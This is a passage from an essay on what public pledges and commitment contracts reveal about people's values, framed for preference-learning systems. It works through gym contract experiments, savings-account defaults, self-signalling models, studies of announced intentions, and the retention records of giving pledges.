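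Jeon and colleagues apply this to what a robot should do, but we can write the concert pledge in the same form by letting the options lead to different years in the woman's life:

- **Options:** she can buy the season ticket, buy single tickets as she goes, or make no plan.
- **Grounding:** the season ticket leads to 9 concerts, single tickets lead to 4, and no plan leads to none.
- **Hypotheses:** each concert is worth either 1 unit to her or nothing. In both cases, tying herself down costs her 2 units of freedom.

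If she values concerts, the options are worth 7, 4 and 0. If she doesn't, they are worth −2, 0 and 0. With α = 0.5, she buys the season ticket 80% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second. After seeing her buy it, a learner that began with even odds would be 84% sure that she values concerts.

That figure depends on the learner having the right list of options. Suppose her friends were organising a group booking and asked each person in turn. Single tickets never came up, and saying no would have caused her 3 units of embarrassment. She would then buy the season ticket 99% of the time if she valued concerts and 62% of the time if she didn't, so the learner should be only 61% sure that she values them. Jeon and colleagues warn that because a learner never observes an implicit set of options, it may assume the wrong set and draw the wrong conclusion.

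The grounding function is at least as hard to specify. The nine concerts could be her own expectation or a forecast based on how other ticket-holders behave. Her own expectation explains the purchase, so a learner that uses a realistic forecast instead may fail to explain a naive buyer's choice.

Jeon and colleagues treat what a speaker says as a choice among the things they could have said. A robot that hears "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but a speaker who wanted that would have asked for it. The same reasoning applies to the concert-goer, who promised to attend once a month when she could have promised to learn to love classical music. Her choice favours the endorsement reading, on which she expects turning up to be the difficult part, but only slightly, because attendance is also easier to promise than love.

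The woman's choice to make a pledge is also evidence, because she could have told a listings website that she likes Brahms, which would have committed her to nothing. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback a meta-choice. Their method combines pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, which is correct only if they are independent given what the person wants. An announcement and a ticket that both came out of one cheerful evening are not independent, so a learner should be careful not to count that enthusiasm twice.

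All these inferences assume that she chose the pledge roughly because of what it would lead to. Economists have tested that assumption with commitments that involve money.

### Contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, ran an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They offered members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks, and 49% chose the conditional payment. Because that option can never be the better deal financially, economists have usually taken choosing it as a sign that people foresee a problem with self-control.

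The researchers also offered the opposite contract, which paid the $80 only to members who went 11 times or fewer, and 31% accepted it. Of the people who took the contract to go more, 43% also took the contract to go less. Some members were offered similar pairs of contracts with other thresholds, and the overlap was 47% at 8 visits and 43% at 16. Some people may want help to exercise more, and a few to exercise less, but no one can need both at the same threshold. If accepting a contract reflected a real wish, people who took one should have been less likely to take the other, but they were more likely to. Among those who accepted the contract for 11 visits or fewer, 67% also accepted the one for 12 or more.

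Carrera and colleagues also measured separately whether members wanted to change their own behaviour. Someone who expects to visit 8 times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she would give up $10 for it, the extra $2 suggests that she welcomes the push to go more often. The researchers estimate that, on average, members would have paid $1.78 for each additional visit by their future selves. But this measure barely predicted who took the contracts to go more. Members who scored one standard deviation higher on it were only about 3 percentage points more likely to take one. Members who overestimated their future attendance most were also somewhat more likely to take the contracts, although on the standard account commitment should appeal to people who see their own weakness.

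The last test varied what members knew about their own attendance. Members expected to visit 11.5 times in four weeks without payment, but those who weren't paid for visits went 7.2 times. At first, the researchers showed a random half of the members a graph of their past visits, which had no effect. In later rounds, they also asked this group to estimate their weekly average from the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This added information made people's forecasts more realistic and increased the value they put on changing their behaviour, but it made them about 8 percentage points less likely to take up the contracts to go more.

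That combination has a plausible explanation. A member who learns that she goes less often than she thought has more reason to want a push, but also more reason to fear that she will miss the target and lose $80. Carrera and colleagues show that, in the standard theory, even moderate uncertainty about how difficult or inconvenient future visits will be should put most people off such contracts, which makes it puzzling that anyone took them.

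### Why would anyone sign both?

Carrera and colleagues suggest that many people misjudged what the contracts were worth to them. Such errors can inflate demand even when people who want a contract and people who don't are equally likely to make them. Suppose that 5% of people want a contract and that everyone makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. Then 4.5% of people want it and take it, while 9.5% take it by mistake. Total take-up is 14%, and fewer than a third of those who sign want the contract.

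Errors can also explain why the same people took both contracts, if some people err more than others. Suppose half the members never err and want neither contract, while the other half accept each contract 40% of the time, more or less at random. Then 20% of all members take each contract, but 40% of those who take one also take the other.

A second explanation is deference. Some people like saying yes, feel pressure to do so, or assume that a university wouldn't offer them something worthless. The pattern looks more like a general readiness to accept unfamiliar offers than an attempt to give the researchers the result they hope for, since no researcher could plausibly want a member to go both more and less.

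Inattention explains little of the take-up of contracts to go less. Only 3.5% of participants failed an attention check, and excluding everyone who failed this or other basic checks reduced take-up only from 31% to 30%. Participants also didn't confuse these contracts with the contracts to go more, since those who expected to visit frequently thought they were more likely to meet the terms of a contract to go more and less likely to meet the terms of a contract to go less. A 2024 reanalysis confirmed the study's main results, according to FORRT's *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

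A softmax learner already allows for noise, so it could absorb some of this. But the learner of Evans and colleagues uses a single α for all of a person's choices, and people may judge a conditional contract much less reliably than a sum of money or a lunch. A readiness to say yes also always favours the offer, so the learner would need to model it separately from symmetrical noise, using data that could reveal it, such as the person's answer to an opposite offer. Discarding everyone who signs both contracts is not enough, because in the gym experiment even taking only the contract to go more was not associated with a stronger measured wish to change.

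### Commitments that are too weak

Some people know what they want but misjudge what it will take to get it. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied this in the Philippines, where a bank marketed a new savings account to low-income households. Customers set a goal, such as school fees or a house repair, and agreed to pay in a fixed amount every week or two. They also chose a penalty, which the bank would give to charity if they fell three payments behind. Customers signed about a week before their first payment was due so that they could decide without being tempted to spend the money, a condition the Thursday promise did not meet.

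Of the 423 people who received the offer, 114 opened an account. Sixty-three of them, or 55%, defaulted, and 35 of these never made a payment after the opening balance. Bad luck doesn't explain this timing well, because illness or job loss should have spread the defaults over the months, and people reported emergencies at a rate of only about 3% a week.

John's preferred explanation is that people chose penalties too small to work. In her model, a person picks the smallest penalty that she thinks will make her save. If she underestimates her present bias, the penalty is too small, so she fails to save and also pays the penalty. In the study, 80% of customers chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed. The earlier concert-goer who took her β to be 0.7 made the same mistake when she relied on embarrassment to make her go. John treats embarrassment in front of friends as a penalty like any other,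 so her explanation applies to a public pledge with little change.

The model also predicts that some people who understand themselves well will refuse to commit. Someone with a strong bias needs a large penalty to make her save, but she would also have to pay it if she fell ill and couldn't save. She may value saving as much as anyone who signs. In that case, a learner that treats refusal as a lack of interest would misjudge her, and might rank her below someone who signed and defaulted within a month.

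John found some support for this. People who showed present bias in choices about money and reported strong temptation were less likely to open the account, while present-biased people who reported little temptation were more likely to open it and default. The evidence is suggestive at best, because only 22% of the defaulters were present-biased on John's measure, which was unrelated to how much temptation people reported.

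Defaults had other causes as well. Nearly all the customers were women, and those with less say over household spending were more likely to default, perhaps because they could not set money aside every week. John also offered a second account that limited withdrawals but required no further deposits, and 42% of people accepted it. Those who did tended to face strong claims on their money from relatives, friends and neighbours. Some probably wanted protection from other people more than from themselves. Their choice still suggests that they valued what they were saving for, such as school fees or a new roof, but it is poor evidence of weak will.

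### The contracts did change behaviour

Defenders of commitment contracts can point out that the contracts worked, and may conclude that they helped people act on values they already had. In the last round of the gym experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some members the contract for 12 or more visits, whether or not they had said they wanted it. Among those who wanted it, attendance rose by 3.5 visits over the four weeks, and 65% reached the target, compared with 22% of similar members without the contract. In the Philippines, people who received John's offer saved on average 429 pesos more than the control group, who saved 27.

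The gym experiment tested that conclusion directly. The contract raised attendance by 4.0 visits among members who had not wanted it, at least as much as among those who had. The effect of the $80 payment therefore does not show that the people who chose the contract had a special wish to be at the gym. Carrera and colleagues also estimate that those who chose it lost the equivalent of about $19 each on average, mainly because they risked forfeiting the $80. This estimate judges people by their long-run preferences, which assumes that what they want when they plan should override what they want when they stay at home.

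The endorsement reading still describes what many people want. On average, gym members did want their future selves to exercise more, but taking the contract was a poor sign of which members wanted this most. A learner that knew only the average result could have guessed that any given member wanted to go more often, and it would have learned little more from seeing that the member had signed the contract.

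### From money to promises

Most of these findings come from an unusual situation, in which a researcher or a bank offers someone an unfamiliar contract. Carrera and colleagues caution that larger stakes might reduce errors. In the studies of penalty contracts that they review, average take-up was 47% when participants risked money from the researchers and 22% when they risked their own. People who risk their own money may well have thought harder about the contract. The gym experiment used the researchers' money, so it may exaggerate how careless people are with a tenth of their income.

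What a pledge reveals about someone's values also depends a lot on who proposed it. Nobody asked the concert-goer to make hers, so a readiness to say yes can't explain it. Someone who signs when a volunteer at a student fair holds out a pen is much more like the gym members. In *I Promise to Work Hard*, Wright, Arora and Wright ran a field experiment in which they asked some students to set a target grade, list what they would do to reach it and sign a non-binding pledge. These students promised to spend more time on the course and aimed for higher grades than the others. The request caused this difference, so a learner would be wrong to infer from the higher targets that these students were more studious.

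People are probably less likely to sign a pledge by mistake than the gym contract, because a pledge such as "I will go to a concert every month" is easier to understand. To judge the gym contract, a member had to estimate her chances of reaching 12 visits and weigh them against $80. However, the consequences of breaking a pledge are harder to judge, because friends may be disappointed, be amused or forget. John's problem of penalties that are too weak should therefore be at least as common with pledges.

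Repetition should help with both problems. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, in which demand for commitment correlated with time inconsistency only after the workers had used the contracts repeatedly. When John's customers were offered a second round, 65% of those who had completed their plans signed up, compared with 29% of those who had defaulted. Some of those who declined may have had nothing left to save for. Even so, a concert-goer who renews her pledge after living with it for a year knows much better what she is agreeing to than she did the first time.

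## What does a pledge reveal if it is partly a claim about who one is?

So far the concert-goer has pledged in order to spend more evenings at the concert hall and fewer on the sofa. On the identity reading, she also benefits from the pledge itself, because it lets her or her friends believe that she is a certain kind of person. That belief can matter a good deal to her even in a month when she hears no music.

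The researchers Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec developed a theory of self-signalling that splits the reward from a choice into two parts. Outcome utility comes from what the choice causes, and diagnostic utility is the pleasure or pain of learning what the choice reveals about oneself. *A Response to Prelec*, by the philosopher Luc Bovens, discusses someone who has given up smoking and is considering just one cigarette. The outcome utility is positive, since he would enjoy the cigarette and one more will hardly matter. The diagnostic utility is negative, because smoking it would be bad news about whether he has really given up. Pledges tend to work the other way round, since they require some sacrifice but feel like good news about oneself. Some dieters, for example, take satisfaction in going to bed hungry because the hunger shows that they are sticking to the diet.

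A person could learn something about herself from her own choice, though this may seem odd, since she presumably knew why she made it.

### Looking back at one's own choice

*Identity, morals, and taboos* (2011), by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, explains this by imperfect memory. People know roughly how much they care about something while they are feeling it, but the feeling fades and the record of what they did remains. They then infer their values from their past choices. Here is a simplified version of the model, with music as the value at stake:

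- Each person is one of two types. The high type gives music a value of v_H, and the low type gives it a lower value, v_L. The probability that someone is the high type is ρ.
- She knows her type when she decides whether to pledge. A pledge costs the high type c_H. It costs the low type a larger amount, c_L, because she would rather spend her evenings elsewhere.
- Later, she recalls her type with probability λ. Otherwise she remembers only whether she pledged, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely she is to be the high type.
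- Her self-esteem is then s times the value she believes she gives to music.

Suppose v_H is 1 and v_L is 0, so that the value she believes she gives to music is simply her probability of being the high type. If she recalls her type, the pledge makes no difference to what she believes. It matters only when she has forgotten, so:

gain from pledging = (1 − λ) × s × (belief after a pledge − belief after no pledge)

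If s is 10 and λ is 0.5, the gain is 5 times the gap between the two beliefs. If c_H is 1, the high type pledges when the gap is at least 0.2. If c_L is 3, the low type pledges when the gap is at least 0.6.

The gap depends on who pledges, which in turn depends on the gap. The solution to this circular problem is an equilibrium, a pattern of pledging in which everyone's later beliefs are correct and nobody would do better by switching.

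If ρ = 0.3, 30 people in every 100 are the high type. If only they pledged, a pledge would prove that someone is the high type, and the gap would be 1. Low types could then gain 5 at a cost of 3, so some of them would pledge too, and each one who did would make a pledge less convincing. If all of them pledged, the belief after a pledge would fall back to 0.3, and a gain of at most 1.5 would not cover the cost. Low types therefore stop joining when the gap is 0.6, because the gain then equals the cost. Since only low types stay silent, the belief after silence is 0 and the belief after a pledge must be 0.6. The 30 high types must then make up 60% of those who pledge, so 50 people in every 100 pledge, including 20 of the 70 low types.

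Now let ρ be 0.7. If everyone pledges, the belief after a pledge stays at 0.7. Nobody is silent, so Bayes' rule doesn't settle what silence would mean, but it is natural to take a silent person for the low type, who saves more by not pledging. The gap between the belief after a pledge and the belief after silence is then 0.7, which is enough for both types to pledge. Everyone gives up 1 or 3 units, and nobody learns anything from the pledges.

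If nobody pledges at ρ = 0.9, the belief after silence is 0.9, and a pledge could raise it to 1 at most. That increase of at most 0.1 yields a gain of at most 0.5, which is less than even the high type's cost. Nobody has a reason to pledge, so in this case people stay silent when the value is already secure.

At 0.9, universal pledging would also sustain itself if people took silence as proof of being the low type. Both types do better when nobody pledges, because the belief about them stays at 0.9 and they avoid the burden of pledging. The example therefore assumes that they settle on silence, though a community with a strong custom of pledging might not.

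| Prior ρ | Share who pledge | Belief after a pledge | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.7 | |
| 0.9 | 0% | | 0.9 |

People who doubt themselves a little are therefore the most likely to pledge. Pledging becomes more common as self-confidence (ρ) rises to 0.6, is universal from 0.6 to 0.8, and disappears above 0.8.

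### The learner as a forgetful self

Like the woman who has forgotten her type, a preference learner that observes her pledge has access to what she did but not to what she felt, so it must infer her type from how each type behaves. The table therefore applies to the learner too, except that the woman sometimes remembers her type, whereas the learner must always infer it.

A pledge to listen to more music is strong evidence about someone who seemed unlikely to care about music, because it raises the probability that they do from 0.1 to 0.6. It is weak evidence about someone whose odds were already even. When people doubt whether they care about music, not pledging identifies those who care little, but when people are secure about it, a devoted listener would also not pledge. Few violinists, for example, promise their friends that they will listen to more music.

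The learner also has to know how sure people are of themselves, which it cannot see either. Suppose it is watching two equally large groups, one with ρ = 0.3 and one with ρ = 0.9, and can't tell them apart. Take 100 people from each. In the first group 50 people pledge, of whom 30 are the high type, and the 50 who stay silent are all the low type. In the second, everyone is silent and 90 are the high type. Among all 50 pledgers, then, 60% are the high type. Among all 150 silent people there are 90 high types, which is also 60%. The learner gets no information at all from seeing a pledge, although in the first group alone the same pledge would have doubled its estimate. (The exact tie comes from the numbers chosen, but any such mixture weakens the evidence.)

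The hill shape also means that a threat to someone's identity can make her either more or less likely to pledge, a feature of the model that Bénabou and Tirole stress. Suppose the concert-goer's confidence is at 0.9 and she has never thought of pledging. Then she nods off during a symphony, a friend teases her, and her confidence falls to 0.7. She now has reason to pledge. If it had fallen to 0.1, the model predicts that she probably would not pledge, since most people at that level are low types who find the claim too hard to keep up. A new pledge from someone who has gone to concerts for years may therefore be evidence that something has recently shaken her confidence, and the learner would be mistaken to record a sudden increase in her love of music.

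### Friends, strangers and people with a lot at stake

If an audience replaces the later self, self-signalling becomes ordinary social signalling, and the arithmetic stays the same. Then λ is the probability that the audience already knows what the pledger is like, and s is the weight she gives to its opinion.

Suppose ρ is 0.3 again and the audience consists of close friends, who know her true tastes with probability 0.8. The gain from pledging is then 2 times the gap. A low type would gain at most 2 and lose 3, so she doesn't pledge. A high type gains 2 and loses 1, so she does, and a pledge therefore proves that someone is a high type. If the audience is instead near-strangers, who know her tastes with probability 0.2, the gain is 8 times the gap. Low types then pledge too, until the gap falls to 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375. By then 80% of people pledge, and a pledge raises the probability that someone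 is a high type only from 0.3 to 0.375.

So a pledge to people who know her well should be better evidence than a pledge to two thousand followers, if she cares equally about both audiences. But she may care more about her friends' opinion, and if it matters four times as much to her, the gain is again 8 times the gap and the advantage disappears. A learner would need some idea of how well the audience knows her and how much she cares about its opinion. In the Stanford workshop experiment described earlier, more students put money at stake when the organiser could see it, and the organiser probably knew little about most of them. A claim can add most to what such an audience believes about someone, so an outsider should infer least from a pledge made to it.

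A person's past can raise the stakes in the same way. Someone with twenty years of season tickets and a wall of records has a large stake in believing that music matters. Bénabou and Tirole find that people with such large endowments escalate their commitments and can end up on a treadmill. In the example, a larger stake means a larger s, and raising s from 10 to 16 with λ at 0.5 has the same effect as moving from the later self to near-strangers. More people pledge, each pledge is weaker evidence, and most of what they give up goes toward preserving what they already believed. A learner that took each larger pledge as a sign of a stronger taste would be wrong about anyone on the treadmill.

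### What a good self-image is for

In the example so far, the woman wants a flattering view of herself because it is pleasant to have. Bénabou and Tirole allow for a second motive, self-control. A person who expects to be tempted later can use her self-image to influence what she does then.

Return to the wet Thursday, with a β of 0.5 and 6 units of immediate effort. Suppose that a concert gives the high type 16 units of later satisfaction and the low type 8, and that the woman can't recall which she is. If she thinks she is the high type with probability p, the evening feels worth

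0.5 × (16p + 8(1 − p)) − 6 = 4p − 2

She goes out if p is at least 0.5. At p = 0.3 the evening feels worth −0.8 and she stays on the sofa. If the memory of her pledge has raised p to 0.6, the evening feels worth 0.4 and she goes.

When she planned the year, she wanted to go whichever type she was, since a high type would gain 16 − 6 = 10 units before discounting and a low type 8 − 6 = 2. Claiming to be a music-lover therefore helps her do what she already wanted to do. It helps even if she is the low type, because her inflated opinion of herself offsets her present bias. A low type who remembered her type correctly would stay at home, like the concert-goer in the first example.

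Not every sign of identity-seeking is therefore a reason to discount a pledge. When self-control is the motive, the identity reading and the endorsement reading are both partly right. The woman is claiming an identity to protect a value she actually holds, and she uses the opinion she will have of herself on Thursday night as a commitment device.

The two motives lead to different reactions if the orchestra cancels its season. Someone who wanted only the esteem has lost little, because she did buy the ticket and can still think of herself as the sort of person who buys one. Someone who was using her self-image to get herself to concerts has lost the concerts, so we would expect her to look for another orchestra.

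Both motives give her a reason to avoid testing the belief too hard. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain taboos on mere thoughts, since even considering a price for something "priceless" can damage the belief that it is beyond price. A married man who works out how much money it would take for him to leave his wife learns something unwelcome about himself, whatever the figure. This makes it harder for a learner to measure values by asking about trade-offs. If someone refuses to say what she would accept to break her pledge, the learner should not record an infinite value, because the refusal may mainly show how much she wants to keep believing in the pledge.

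### When other people notice an intention

Psychologists have also tested whether recognition for an intention can reduce the effort people put into carrying it out. The idea comes from Robert Wicklund and Peter Gollwitzer's self-completion theory, whose core assumption is that the indicators of an identity can substitute for one another (Gollwitzer, 1987). Someone who wants to be a scientist can show it by giving lectures, advising students, buying the right equipment or just describing herself as one. If she lacks one indicator, she points to another, and the indicators count for more when other people see them.

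An announced intention might be one of these indicators. If so, when an audience notices the intention, the person gets some of what she wanted before acting on it. *When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009) tested this in four experiments with students at German universities.

In the first, 49 psychology students wrote down their two most important study intentions for the coming week, such as doing more statistics. The experimenter read some students' intentions, supposedly to check that they had understood the instructions. She told the others that the page was there by mistake and that she would throw it away. A week later, the students reported on which days they had acted on each intention. Students whose intentions she had read averaged 1.92 days, compared with 2.70 for the others.

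The second experiment directly measured the behaviour of 32 law students who were strongly committed to a legal career. They rated how far they intended to make the best possible use of educational opportunities in law. The experimenter either read the answer and asked the student to confirm it, or had the student drop the anonymous form in a box. She then asked for help choosing criminal cases for a study package. The students could try to solve as many cases as they liked in 45 minutes, and could finish the last one if time ran out. Those whose answers she had read worked for 41.5 minutes on average, and the others for 45.7.

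In the third study, 63 psychology students were asked whether they intended to watch tapes of therapy sessions. A second experimenter then gave them a 40-minute recording of a therapist and client, in what looked like an unrelated study of eye contact, and told them they could stop whenever they wanted. Among students who hoped to become clinical psychologists, those whose intention had been ignored watched for an average of 34.2 minutes, and those whose intention had been noticed watched for 29.5. The difference came entirely from the strongly committed students, who said they would change universities to get better training. They averaged 39.2 minutes when their intention had been ignored and 28.0 when it had been noticed. The less committed students averaged 30.9 and 30.7, and students aiming at other fields showed no effect either.

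The last experiment measured how much twenty-four law students felt like jurists. All of them listed their career intentions. Some then told these to the experimenter and two supposed fellow students, while the others rated pictures of landscapes. Next, the students saw five photographs of the same German Supreme Court judge, arranged from small to large above a line, and marked how much they felt like a jurist at that moment. Those who had shared their intentions marked 4.19 on average, against 3.10 for the others.

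On this theory, the concert-goer's friends admire her season ticket and she already feels like a concert-goer, so in November she finds it easier to stay at home. In the third experiment, the drop appeared only among students who cared most about the identity. If that result is right, a broken public pledge can come from a strong attachment to an identity as well as from a weak one, and a learner that sees only the unused ticket could be wrong to conclude that she never cared.

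Whether the experiments support Bénabou and Tirole's model is less clear. The experimenters decided which intentions to notice, so being noticed was no evidence about what kind of person a student was. A rational student looking back should have drawn the same conclusion about herself whether or not her intention was noticed. The notice may have made the intention easier to remember, which would fit the model, or people may simply enjoy recognition whether or not it is informative. The hill shape could then explain why only committed students slackened. Recognition that lifts someone from 0.7 to 0.9 takes her past the point where she needs to prove anything, while the same recognition might encourage someone who starts at 0.1. This explanation is a guess that none of the four experiments tested.

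### Thirteen people and a therapy video

The most striking result, the gap of 11 minutes, comes from about 13 students. The gap is almost three standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individuals ordinarily vary), while the average heights of men and women differ by about two. It is hard to believe that having someone glance at a questionnaire could have so large an effect. With 13 people, a difference had to be at least about 1.2 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a modest effect could reach it only if the study's estimate greatly exaggerated that effect.

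The other results also have weaknesses. The first experiment relied on students' reports of their own behaviour. The comparison among all the aspiring clinical psychologists was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. In the fourth experiment, one group had just talked about careers in law while the other had looked at landscapes, and that alone might have made the first group feel more like jurists. That experiment also didn't measure effort, so nobody has shown in the same students that feeling more like a jurist leads to putting less effort into law. In the finding's favour, the three tests of behaviour used different tasks and all gave results in the same direction, and Gollwitzer and colleagues had predicted that uncommitted students would show no effect.

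A direct replication would settle much of this, but none seems to have been published. Glessmer looked through later work in *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?* (2025) and found no clear answer. Gollwitzer's publication list at NYU, *Peter Gollwitzer*, includes several later studies of identity goals but none with a title that mentions replication, though the list has no entries for 2021 or 2022.

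Two of those later studies bear on the theory. Glessmer reports that Sciara and colleagues (2023) found medical and law students with strong but incomplete identity goals posting many symbols of their future careers on Instagram, as the theory predicts. Lalot and colleagues (2019) found that people who thought of themselves as green generally had stronger intentions to act green, but this link disappeared among those who had already done a lot and also learned that a majority shared their values. That looks like the far side of Bénabou and Tirole's hill, where people secure in an identity stop investing in it. Neither study tested whether announcing an intention makes people less likely to carry it out. Gollwitzer also co-authored both, so they are not independent support for the theory.

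In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. If the effect in Gollwitzer's first experiment shrank in proportion, it would drop from 0.60 standard deviations to about 0.23. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take around 600 students, and an experiment with 49 would detect it about one time in eight.

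Some closely related findings have also failed replication attempts. The FLoRA Replication Atlas' *Studies published in the 2000s* lists one failed replication of work by Mazar and colleagues on how people cheat a little while still thinking of themselves as honest, which Bénabou and Tirole cite in support of their theory. It also lists one failed replication of Sachdeva and colleagues' *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, which reported that people gave less to charity after describing themselves in flattering moral terms. One failed replication makes related, untested findings less credible, though it doesn't refute the original finding.

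A learner should therefore treat premature satisfaction as a possible reason for a broken pledge. It should give perhaps even odds that the effect exists and expect it to be small if it does, but it should not predict that public pledgers will do 30% less than private ones.

### When an audience increases effort

People usually expect the opposite, that going public makes them more likely to act. Gollwitzer and colleagues describe two explanations. The first is consistency. Someone who states an intention publicly commits herself to a view of herself, such as "I am a productive person", and then acts in line with it. Robert Cialdini and co-authors found that public commitment had stronger effects on people with a greater need for consistency. The second explanation is accountability, which psychologists associate with Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. People work harder when they expect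 to explain themselves to an audience, and the effect depends partly on how competent and powerful the audience is and whether it can identify them.

The two explanations, consistency and accountability, have different implications for a learner. Consistency is a version of the identity reading, and it should keep motivating someone after everyone else has forgotten the pledge. Accountability doesn't depend on identity, since a student may finish an essay because her tutor will ask about it, without wanting to be a scholar or believing she is one.

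*When goals are known* (2020), a set of four studies by Howard Klein and three colleagues, provides evidence for accountability. Participants were more committed to a goal, and performed better, when someone of higher status knew about it. The studies had 890 participants in total, according to Florida Tech's *Goals & Audience*, far more than the German experiments.

Ohio State University's *Share your goals* (2019) describes one of the studies, in which 171 undergraduates each moved a slider on a screen to the number 50 as many times as possible, then set a goal for a second attempt. A lab assistant checked some of the students' goals. For one group he wore a suit and introduced himself as a doctoral-level expert on the topic. For another he wore casual clothes and said he was a community college student working part time. Students who showed their goal to the "expert" were more committed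 to it than those who showed it to the "part-timer", and performed better than everyone else. Telling the part-timer was no better than telling nobody. A similar study found that students who cared more about what the assistant thought of them were more likely to reach their goals.

In the longest study, 292 students set challenging grade goals at the start of a semester. Those who told people of higher status were more likely to achieve their goals. That comparison is less convincing if students chose whom to tell, since a student who tells a professor may already be more determined than one who tells a younger brother.

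Klein has said that the 2009 results run counter to most research in the field, and that popular advice to keep goals secret, including a TED talk with more than six million views, oversimplifies a single article. That criticism of the advice is fair, but the newer studies don't show that the 2009 finding was wrong. Gollwitzer and colleagues made a claim about identity goals, and hardly anyone's identity depends on moving sliders. The audiences also differed. Klein's assistant came to check on a goal, so the students had a reason to meet it. In the therapy-video experiment, one person noticed the students' intention and another ran what appeared to be a different study, so the students had no reason to think anyone would compare what they intended with what they did. An audience that admires a promise and then loses interest could plausibly reduce effort, even if an audience that checks increases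 it. Testing that would require an experiment with both kinds of audience and a goal that people care about as part of who they are.

If scrutiny by a respected person improves performance even on a task as dull as moving a slider, then a learner can infer little from a pledge kept under scrutiny about how much the person values what she pledged. Scrutiny also affects some people more than others. *The Effects of Goal Publicity and Self-Monitoring on Escalation of Goal Commitment* (2020) reports three experiments on people who had failed at a goal. High self-monitors, who adjust their behaviour to how others see them, were more likely to persist after a public failure than after a private one. Low self-monitors persisted about equally in both cases. The concert-goer's return after three missed concerts would therefore be better evidence of her interest in music if she cares little what people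 think of her.

The wording of a pledge may also affect what kind of audience it attracts. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest that committed people might avoid the harmful effect of recognition by naming a definite frequency or standard that others can check. Friends can check the woman's promise of a concert every month, but they could only congratulate her if she announced that she was becoming a music person. The researchers also suggest, based partly on work by Minjung Koo and Ayelet Fishbach, that wording that expresses commitment to an identity should do less harm than wording that implies progress towards it. The FLoRA Replication Atlas lists one replication of that work, with mixed results, so a learner has better reason to look for a number in a pledge than to analyse its tone.

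## What do kept and broken giving pledges show?

Giving pledges usually do specify how much to give, and some people made theirs more than fifteen years ago. The experiments described so far mostly followed people for weeks or months, so the records of these pledges provide rare long-term evidence. Two pledges are especially well documented. Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge is a lifetime commitment to give at least a tenth of one's income to highly effective charities. The Giving Pledge is a commitment by billionaires to give at least half of their wealth to charity.

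### Three evaluations of the 10% Pledge

Giving What We Can has published three recent evaluations of its own work, and its view of how long people keep giving has changed each time. In its *2020–2022 impact evaluation* (2023), the average recorded gift per pledger seemed to rise with the age of the pledge. Some pledgers stopped recording gifts, but increases from the others more than made up for this. The organisation called this surprising and was not confident that it would find the same result again.

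It did not. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, separated two things that the average combines: how many pledgers record a gift in a given year, and how much those people give. Among those who pledged between 2020 and 2023, the amount hardly changed from year to year and averaged about $8,500. The number of people recording a gift fell quickly. Whitfield fitted a curve to everyone who pledged between 2013 and 2023, with t as the number of years since the pledge:

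share recording a gift = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t

This gives 59% in the first year (t = 0), 44% in the second, 36% in the third and 29% after five years. The average across all pledgers therefore falls from about $5,000 to about $2,500, even though those who continue give as much as before. They would have had to double their gifts to keep the average at about $5,000.

Gifts did grow over time among people who pledged between 2009 and 2012, but Whitfield excluded this group as unrepresentative of later pledgers. The average could also rise while most pledgers were giving nothing, because fewer than 1% of donors accounted for half of all the money recorded in the first evaluation.

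Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers drop out faster than Whitfield had estimated, but that those who stay give more over time. These revisions roughly cancel out, so the organisation still expects the average new pledger to give about $100,000 over a lifetime. That average helps a charity plan its budget, but a preference learner trying to understand one pledger needs to know how likely she is to keep giving.

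The records are also an imperfect measure of giving. Pledgers don't have to record their gifts, and some give faithfully for years without doing so. Other records overstate giving. Until recently, if a pledger reported a monthly donation, the system kept counting it until she cancelled the entry, even if she had stopped paying. Whitfield's preliminary estimate is that correcting this could lower recorded lifetime donations by 20% or more.

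### The pledgers who recorded nothing

Whitfield tried to find out what happened to the people with no recorded gifts. A survey asked a sample of pledgers how much they had given in 2023. Among those who had recorded nothing that year, only 48 replied (about 10%, compared with 37% of the rest of the sample). Of these, 20 confirmed that they had given nothing to highly effective charities, and 28 said they had given something.

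These 48 people had given an average of $4,500 that did not appear in the records. If the roughly 5,300 pledgers with no recorded gifts had all been like them, the organisation would have missed nearly $25 million in a single year. Whitfield found this implausible and suspected that people who had given were more likely to reply.

To check, the organisation wrote to 50 of the people who had not answered, and tried 25 of them again on LinkedIn. Six gave a figure, and all six said zero. Two more said they had given but didn't say how much. One was unsure how much had gone to highly effective charities, and the other believed some had.

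Chance would rarely produce a difference as large as that between six out of six and 20 out of 48 (p < 0.01), but this comparison leaves out the two people who said they had given. If both count as givers to effective charities, six out of eight gave nothing, and the same test gives p ≈ 0.13. The follow-up supports Whitfield's suspicion, but less strongly than the first p-value suggests.

Non-response can badly distort a survey like this. Suppose that 20 of every 100 pledgers with no recorded gifts did in fact give, and that 30% of givers answer the survey but only 5% of non-givers, who would have to admit to giving nothing. Six givers and four non-givers then reply. The response rate is 10% and most replies come from givers, much as in the real survey, even though only 20 of the 100 gave.

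In this example, a reply raises the probability that someone gave from 20% to 60%. Not replying lowers it only to 16%, because 14 of the 20 givers also ignored the email. So a learner should infer very little from one person's silence, even when it has good reason to distrust the survey as a whole.

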